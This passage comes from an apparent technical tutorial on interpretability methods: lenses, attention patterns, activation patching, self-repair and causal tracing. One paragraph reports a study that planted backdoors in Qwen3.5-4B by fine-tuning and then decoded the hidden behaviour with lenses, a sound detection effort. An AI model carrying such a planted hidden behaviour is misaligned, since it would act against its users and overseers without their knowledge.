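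The order reverses when the lenses are judged on predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect". That's fair if the aim is to find intermediate steps, though they designed the test sets on which their lens wins. The swaps are stronger evidence because their results depend on what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues also say the logit lens captures much of the same content in later layers and is very useful in practice.

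### What the Jacobian lens misses

The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round this by averaging the states that come just before a given word. The resulting lens works for longer words, but it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does.

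In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they contain something that an average taken all the way to the final layer fails to find. We could therefore conclude very little from an empty early reading on the running prompt.

This lens also misses most of what the model represents. The vocabulary has more tokens than the model's states have dimensions, so a combination of enough token directions can reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only combinations of a few tokens, typically up to 25, with positive weights. These combinations never account for more than 10% of the variance of the states. The features the lens misses mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

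That small share can matter a great deal. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the part of an intermediate concept that lies inside this space changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. But some behaviours don't need this space at all. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer. The model could therefore be using a circuit for breaking lines that the Jacobian lens doesn't reveal.

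### Tests by other researchers

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 small and medium failed. The test used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's final top prediction. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the two lenses were nearly tied at the remaining layer. The author had fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 changed little. Skipping more of the early positions improved the Jacobian lens's ranks up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

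The author notes that the result covers one family of models with at most 355 million parameters, and that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The small sample is probably not the explanation, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten prompts to beat both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5.

A bigger problem is that the replication tested how well the lens predicts tokens and didn't search for intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so the replication agrees with them on this point. It also found that the Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. This is a more serious result for a method that averages over later positions, but it still doesn't show whether the lens finds intermediate steps. Rankings can also make the lens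 look better than it is. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the lens came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but only by predicting commas and other common filler. For now, the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in GPT-2 small.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning it, then used the lenses to decode the differences between the altered and original models. They checked how highly a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. When they decoded differences in weights, the Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The results were mixed for differences in activations.

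A refined version, the J++-lens, improved the weight-based ranking in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar states, then weights the groups so that the lens finds the intermediate steps in a set of labelled tasks. Those tasks had nothing to do with backdoors, so the gain on backdoors is stronger evidence for this version than success at finding intermediate steps would be, since the group weights are fitted to find them.

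There is also evidence that the plain logit lens is sometimes good enough. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* to estimate when a model settles on an answer while writing out its reasoning. They count the model as committed once the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. In four combinations of model and benchmark, a tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no label at least 99.2% of the time.

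Such labels are coarse, though, and two lenses can easily agree on them if most steps are clear cases. The dispute over English in the middle layers was about which of two words had the higher probability, and there the choice of lens affected the answer. A researcher can run both lenses and check whether the conclusion changes.

### What an average cannot show

All three lenses map a state forwards to words, so none of them can show how the model arrived at that state. Two prompts that produce the same state at layer ℓ get the same reading, even if different heads produced it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how content gets into the space their lens reads.

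The lenses don't show which component uses the state either. A Jacobian adds up the effects along every path from layer ℓ to the output. If one head responds to a direction by raising the score of "Mary" by 2 and another by lowering it by 2, their effects add up to zero, although both heads read the direction.

Averaging over texts loses more information. Suppose the toy model's third coordinate raises the score of B in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the Jacobian lens misses the coordinate, even though the model uses it in every context.

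A lens can also show a concept that the model does not depend on for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all four. They then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" on a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Because the readings were so similar across the tasks, only the swap showed which tasks depended on the concept.

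On the running prompt, the missing piece was the relay head's signal, which means either "skip John" or "skip the fourth token". If it means "skip John", it lowers the score of "John", but only in the rare texts where a later head would otherwise copy that name. If it means "skip the fourth token", it lowers the score of a different word in almost every text, so no particular word would stand out in an average over a thousand texts. The Jacobian lens would therefore probably show almost nothing in either case. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that holds the attention patterns fixed while taking derivatives. It would miss the signal completely, because the signal works only by changing where the copying head attends.

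## Reading attention patterns

Plotting attention patterns is the obvious way to look for an effect like that of the relay signal in the toy circuit. The plot for one head has a row for each position and a column for each position it can read from, and the weights in each row add up to 1. These are the exact weights the model used, whereas a lens reading is an approximation. However, it is a mistake to treat them as a measure of how much each word matters.

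### Where a head reads and what it copies

A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position that reads and a key vector at each position that it can read from. The dot product of the two gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

q(i) = W_Q · x(i) and k(j) = W_K · x(j)

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m)), summed over all positions m up to i

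Here d is the number of coordinates in a query vector. As before, the head then adds Σ A(i, j) · W · x(j) to the stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, so one can treat them as a single object, the QK circuit. Likewise, the output and value matrices matter only through their product, the OV circuit. An attention pattern shows the result of the QK circuit and nothing of the OV circuit.

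The split between where a head attends and what it copies shows up in the mistakes of one-layer models. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and what it copies from "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head copies the same thing from "keep" in both cases, so it also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their models.

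To see how a pattern can mislead, suppose that a head at the final "to" of the running prompt reads from only two positions:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of W · x(j) | Length of what the head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "Mary" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The pattern suggests that the head mostly reads "When", but the vector that it takes from "Mary" is more than five times as long.

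In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose using the length in the last column instead of the weight. They tested this on BERT, a transformer that reads a text in both directions, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights made no difference to the model's predictions. The lengths explain why, because the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were about the same.

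Kobayashi and colleagues used both measures to match each English word to its German counterpart in a German-to-English translation model. At the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 for the weights and 25.0 for the lengths. These figures assume that a row of the pattern concerns the English word the model has just taken in. If the row is instead assumed to concern the word the model is about to write, the error rates rise to 47.7 and 41.4. A row at the final "to" has the same ambiguity, since it may serve to process "to" or to predict "Mary".

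A vector's length still leaves out its direction, so we can't tell from length alone whether the vector raises or lowers the score of "Mary". Long vectors from two positions can also cancel each other. Direct logit attribution by position accounts for direction, but it measures only direct effects on the output.

### Weight parked on the first token

In many language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token, even when it is an ordinary word. This pattern is called an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives the token a high attention score. Its value vector is also short, so the head copies little from the token.

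Models' learning of attention sinks has at least two compatible explanations. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help a model avoid blending information from different positions too much (over-mixing). The other explanation is that a head's softmax weights must add up to 1, so when the head has nothing to do, the weights have to go somewhere harmless.

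*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this second idea for an invented task. Each sequence has a start token with no content, one trigger token, and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all tokens so far, except the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

The proof for one layer is by contradiction. If the head put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at some position where it should output zero, W would have to map those tokens to almost nothing. Then exchanging one such token for another with different content would hardly change the output at the trigger, although the correct average changes. So as the worst-case error shrinks, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only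 that at least one layer has a sink at one such position. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, a single layer can solve the task exactly and put no weight on the start token.

Models that Ran-Milo trained on the task were consistent with this. In one model with four layers of four heads each, a head in the last layer put almost no attention on the start token, while other heads had strong attention sinks there.

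The theorems hold for attention-only models of any depth, but only on one artificial task, so they don't establish why GPT-2 has sinks. Some heads in real models do behave in ways that resemble the task, however. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B, which Barbero and colleagues studied, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another head, in Llama 2 7B, attends to varied positions in code but to the first token in Wikipedia text.

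If nearly all of a row's weight is on the first token, the head is probably idle at that position. Deleting the first column makes the plot easier to read, but rescaling the remaining weights can be misleading. If a head puts 0.98 on "When", 0.015 on "Mary" and 0.005 on "John", then after deleting "When" and rescaling, it would appear to give "Mary" 75% of its attention. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector is a safer way to make the plot readable.

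### Positions that hold information from elsewhere

An attention plot labels its columns with words, but a head reads the residual stream, to which earlier layers have already added information from other positions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

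The top pair of features behind this match was one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the country clearly affects the weight, but Ivory Coast was an unusually strong example.

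Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can build on an earlier one, depending on whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. If the output enters the values, the two attention patterns multiply. Suppose that a head at "gave" puts 0.8 on "Mary", and that a later head at "to" puts 0.5 on "gave". Together they carry information from "Mary" to "to" with a weight of 0.4, even if the later head puts no weight on "Mary". In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, removing all such combined paths made little difference, but they suspect that these paths matter more in larger models. If the output enters the queries, or the keys as in the Zambian example, it changes the later head's pattern, and multiplying the patterns doesn't capture this effect.

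### Heads with several roles

A head that appears to have one function on a set of similar prompts may have others on different text. Earlier research at Anthropic had found a head in Haiku that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the two halves of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and joins the pieces of long words such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, so it is unlikely that they are a single behaviour. Even these descriptions were incomplete, because when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

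The head from the Zambian example shows that a plausible reading of an attention pattern can be wrong. It often attends between places, people and teams, which could suggest that it links teams to their players, but it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues therefore suspected that it picks out whatever doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each say five cities are in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. On ordinary text, many examples didn't clearly fit this rule, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does.

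A head can also be less specialised than it first appears. One head seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions, but its strongest examples included none. It seems to have a single, more general role of copying content that the model has marked as relevant, although Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced. Attention patterns on indirect object prompts alone therefore support claims only about what a head does on those prompts.

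### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two 2019 papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, on tasks such as text classification. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in each word. They also constructed very different weights that led to almost the same prediction.

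In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one example at a time while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so a trained model might never produce those weights. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. Even where this worked, a simpler model guided by the alternative weights did worse at the task than one guided by the originals, so the original weights did contain useful information. They also compared learned weights with uniform ones to check whether a task needs attention at all. They argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

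The objection about alternative weights also applies to today's models. Moving attention weight from one position to another changes almost nothing if the vector W · x(j) is nearly the same at both positions, or if it is very short at both, as it is at BERT's separ
tokens.

The comparison with gradients is less convincing, because gradients have limits of their own. Kobayashi and colleagues note that a gradient, like an attention weight, ignores the size of the input. Elhage and colleagues add that when a head puts almost all its weight on one position, small changes to the key there barely affect the weights. The gradient is tiny, even though the head attends to that position because of its key. A disagreement between the two measures therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

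Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention should be tested as part of the whole model. This matters even more for transformers, which can have hundreds of heads that build on or compensate for each other. Their uniform baseline also suggests a simple way to check a single head, by replacing its pattern with equal weights and seeing whether the behaviour changes. On balance, although a pattern is good evidence of where one head reads, it is poor evidence of which input words the answer depends on.

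### Which features cause the match

An attention pattern also doesn't show why a head attends to a position. In the running prompt, a head that puts a high weight on the first "John" could be responding to that particular name, to any name, or to a place in the sentence.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break attention scores down using learned features. They approximate the state at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error term. A score is the product of two states with the QK matrix between them, so multiplying out the sums turns it into a sum over pairs of features, one from the position that reads and one from the position it reads from.

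Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier graphs held the attention patterns fixed, so they only showed that the model had copied "Sally" from earlier in the prompt. Anthropic's newer method shows that the relevant heads attend more to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues then removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only from the calculation of these heads' scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so other heads had probably been compensating.

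One large attention weight can also have several independent causes. For example, when a prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matches one for "the token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The attention pattern would show both matches as a single bright cell.

This method explains scores, but the weights also depend on competition between positions. Suppose a copying head gives "Mary" and "John" a score of 3 each and ignores everything else. Both get a weight of 0.5. If a signal lowers the score of "John" to 0, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.95, although its own score hasn't changed. An analysis of the score for "Mary" would miss the cause. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they still have to find the important suppressing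 effects by hand.

Other researchers do not break states down into a long list of learned features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space that queries and keys share into interpretable subspaces, such as one for semantic categories.

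### Training attention to be sparse

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) changes the model to make it easier to analyse. The method adds a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open, and a closed gate sets that connection's attention weight to exactly zero. The method then trains the model further to use as few connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to a target. After gating, the weights no longer have to add up to 1, so a head can switch off without a sink.

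GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A larger model, OLMo-7B, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and connections by patching them one at a time, and counted how many of the top-ranked ones they had to keep to account for 90% of the logit difference. On tasks that included indirect object identification, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. For one prompt that required copying a string of letters, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original.

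The results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues on predicting opposites, which both groups studied. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model's path from "large" to "small" runs mainly through five heads, compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The keys respond to features for both "large" and "opposite", much as Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku for the French word "petit".

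It's less clear what a small circuit in the sparse model reveals about the original. The training rewards the model for reorganising its connections, and two models can predict text with similar accuracy while working differently. The circuit sizes also depend on the 90% threshold and on a simple ranking of parts, which may overstate how many parts the original needs. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

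### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best case for reading attention patterns, because the patterns, the weights and interventions all support the same account. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. If A hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds nothing to the prediction.

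Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, so at B it records that the token before was A. The induction head's query at the second A then matches this record in the key at B. To rule out ordinary associations between words, they ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended as predicted.

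"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also checks the weights of induction heads. Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding gives a matrix of how each token, when attended to, changes the score of each possible output token. If a head copies, this matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of similar tokens raise their own scores. The QK circuit should also have positive eigenvalues if it matches identical tokens. All the induction heads scored very high on both measures. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

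The intervention on "Aunt Sally" supports the same account in a much larger model. Removing what the heads matched on stopped the repetition. Kamath and colleagues also found heads that copy information about "Aunt" onto the position of "Sally", as the previous-token head does in the small model.

Even here, the induction head's attention pattern alone would not show that the head depends on the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues also corrected their diagram of how the heads combine after finding a bug in their code. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

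In Haiku's middle layers, the matching is looser. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem, although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. A measure that counts only attention after exact repeats would miss this. Feature attribution shows that the head matches the vowel sound at the end of the line, then copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

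## Running a patching experiment and reading its result

To find out whether the model's answer depends on a head, researchers usually turn to activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. With the running prompt, they could be:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher stores its internal states.
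2. In the corrupted run, it reads the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one state, such as a head's output at the final "to", with the stored clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The result is a normalised score:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

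LD is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs. Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The score is 2.1/7 = 0.3. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean LD. Scores can also fall outside this range. If the patched run gave −4.2, the score would be −0.1, so the head's clean output would be lowering the logit of "Mary" relative to "John".

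Researchers typically repeat the patched run for every head and plot the scores. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.3 can't be read as a 30% share of the effect.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is called denoising because it puts a clean state into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, and Wang and colleagues used it for their relay-head patches. If the corrupted prompts had a logit difference of about −3.55, as symmetry suggests, the patch that swapped the giver moved the logit difference 95% of the way from its clean value to its corrupted value.

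Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They use logic gates to show how much the results of the two tests can differ when the output depends on two components, A and B, and the researcher patches only A.

| How A and B produce the output | Noising A | Denoising A |
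|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough (A OR B) | Changes nothing | Restores everything |
| Both are needed (A AND B) | Breaks the output | Restores nothing |
| A feeds B, and only B feeds the output | Breaks the output | Restores everything |

With an OR gate, noising components A and B one at a time would suggest that neither matters. With an AND gate, denoising them one at a time would suggest the same. *PatchLens* states that if copying a state into another run leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". The AND gate is a counterexample, because A carries information that the output needs, but denoising A has no effect while B is still corrupted.

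In real models, a head that needs both the output of an earlier head and another input behaves like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. The later MLPs of GPT-2 small also resemble an OR gate, because the model can lose any one of them but not all of them. To find an OR gate by noising, a researcher has to patch several components at once. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more, so in practice the researcher needs a hypothesis about which components belong together.

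Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising any one of these components (either word's embedding, the head or the neuron) breaks the output. Denoising a single component restores the output only if that component is the neuron, because its clean output already reflects the head's contribution.

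A successful denoising patch identifies a set of states that together carry enough information for the later layers to produce the correct output, but it doesn't identify the circuit that produced those states. In the extreme case, restoring the final vector at the last position gives a score of 1 in any model and on any task.

### Choosing the other prompt

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. If a head's output is identical in both, overwriting one with the other changes nothing, even if the model depends on that head. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit of every name when the next word should be a person's name. Without it, the model might continue with "the" instead of "Mary". But the head adds the same amount in the prompt where Mary is the giver, so its patching score is 0.

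Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country. To find the components that establish that the answer is a country, a researcher would need a prompt that doesn't ask for one.

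For the running prompt, the choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can find. These examples adapt Heimersheim and Nanda's list:

| Other prompt | What differs from the running prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave …" | The right name and where it stands | States that carry either one |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave …" | The right name, but not where it stands | States that carry the name |
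| "When Mary and John …, Anna gave …" | Whether a name occurs twice | States that register the repetition |
| "When Anna and Paul …, Carol gave …" | All the names, and whether one occurs twice | Most of what handles the names |

Even the last prompt has the same language and sentence structure as the running prompt and also requires a name, so patching between them does not reveal the components that handle these shared features.

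Zhang and Nanda measured how much the result depends on which names are corrupted. They patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the answer to the output. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, they detected all three with almost every version of the method.

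Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between the prompts while exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To test a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis covers.

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, so they don't have to write a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found different heads when they added noise than when they swapped names. With noise, a first-layer head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it on two of the three metrics. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it would not normally reach, and recommend swapping words where possible.

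### Replacing a state without a matching prompt

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a carefully matched prompt. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average over many texts, and resampling uses its output on another text. Resampling is therefore a form of noising that often uses an unrelated source prompt.

Suppose a head's output along some direction is 6 when a name occurs twice and 4 when it doesn't, and both cases are equally common. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes the information about repetition but also removes a constant 5 that later components may rely on. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes only the information about repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a component's output.

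They generally prefer patching between matched prompts to ablation, because ablation affects every use of a component at once. If removing a head harms the answer to "The Colosseum is in", the head might process the landmark, the language or the kind of question. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark alone. But ablation can reveal components that matched prompts hide, such as the head that favours all names, provided the metric also registers that head's effect.

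### Choosing what to measure

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" wouldn't show the effect of a head that favours all names equally, because its effects on the two names cancel out. The probability of "Mary" would show it, but probabilities have other problems.

The main problem with measuring a patch's effect by probability is that the same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability. In a choice between two words, adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 0.7% to 4.7% if its logit starts 5 below the other word's, and from 27% to 73% if it starts 1 below. A component can therefore look decisive only because others have already brought the two logits close together. Accuracy has this problem in a more extreme form, since a component gets credit only if it changes which word ranks first.

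Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in this task, and Zhang and Nanda detected both using the logit difference. When they swapped the giver, the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, just under the detection threshold. When they replaced all three mentions with unrelated names, the probability was about 0.0005 before patching, and neither head was detected using probability.

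Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can rise even when a patch adds nothing in favour of "Mary". Suppose a patch damages the corrupted run so badly that the model no longer prefers either name. The logit difference then rises from −3.5 to 0, which gives a score of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the "Mary" logit rose or the "John" logit fell. A corrupted prompt that mentions neither name also helps, because its logit difference should already be near 0.

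### Patching a single path

When a researcher patches a head's output, every later component receives the new value. Path patching sends the new value to just one of them and leaves the rest with the original. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that a researcher can't distinguish with ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the second, A affects the model's output directly, while B receives A's output and strengthens or cancels its effect. Patching only the direct path from A to the model's output has an effect only in the second case.

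In the toy circuit with the relay head, sending a corrupted relay signal only to the copying head would remove the model's preference for "Mary". Sending it only to the output would barely change that preference. A researcher would learn that the relay head works through the copying head, but not what the relay head's signal means.

Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, using a name swap to corrupt the prompt and the logit difference to measure the effect. They found only seven of the 13 heads in the main groups they were looking for. They concluded that recovering the full circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

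### When the rest of the model compensates

When a component is removed, later components often change their output in a way that compensates, which is called self-repair. The answer's logit then falls by less than the removed component's direct contribution plus whatever later components lose without it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer or MLP with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

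Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair by removing single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

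Self-repair has been found in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. On average it made up for only part of the removed head's contribution, but the amount varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, an ablation result can't be corrected by a single percentage.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. If S is the factor by which it divides before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards, and no later component changes its output, then

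change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes the final vector slightly shorter, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component's output has changed.

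For one head in Pythia-160M, tested on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, replacing the head's output with a resampled one increased the scaling from normalisation on 91% of tokens. Replacing it with the mean did so on 99%, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30% for normalisation's contribution, but they describe this figure once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the repair.

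Another part of the repair comes from erasure, which also made direct logit attribution misleading in GELU-4L. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 although the head's direct effect was 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP, but that these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

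These mechanisms make it less likely that self-repair is mainly a learned safeguard. Rushing and Nanda suggest that much of it may be a by-product of ablation, but they also discuss the possibility that many heads can do the same job and the earliest one to act reduces how much the others contribute.

Partial repair can make ablation understate a component's effect, but Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out to someone building a circuit. Borderline components are likely to end up on the wrong side of a threshold. Comparing a head's direct effect with the result of removing it shows where repair is hiding part of the head's effect, but this only works for heads that act directly on the output, which the relay head does not.

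### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied patching to factual recall. They added noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject and then restored clean states to see which ones brought back the right answer, a method they called causal tracing. Among the MLPs, the largest effects came from early and middle layers at the subject's last token. They proposed that the model retrieves the fact there, and developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights of one of these MLPs.

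Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Adding noise to the subject produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but this peak did not stand out when they replaced the subject with another one. Across several versions of the experiment, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

The metric affected how important the last subject token appeared relative to the middle ones. With replaced subjects, the summed effects at the last token were 4.33 times those at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

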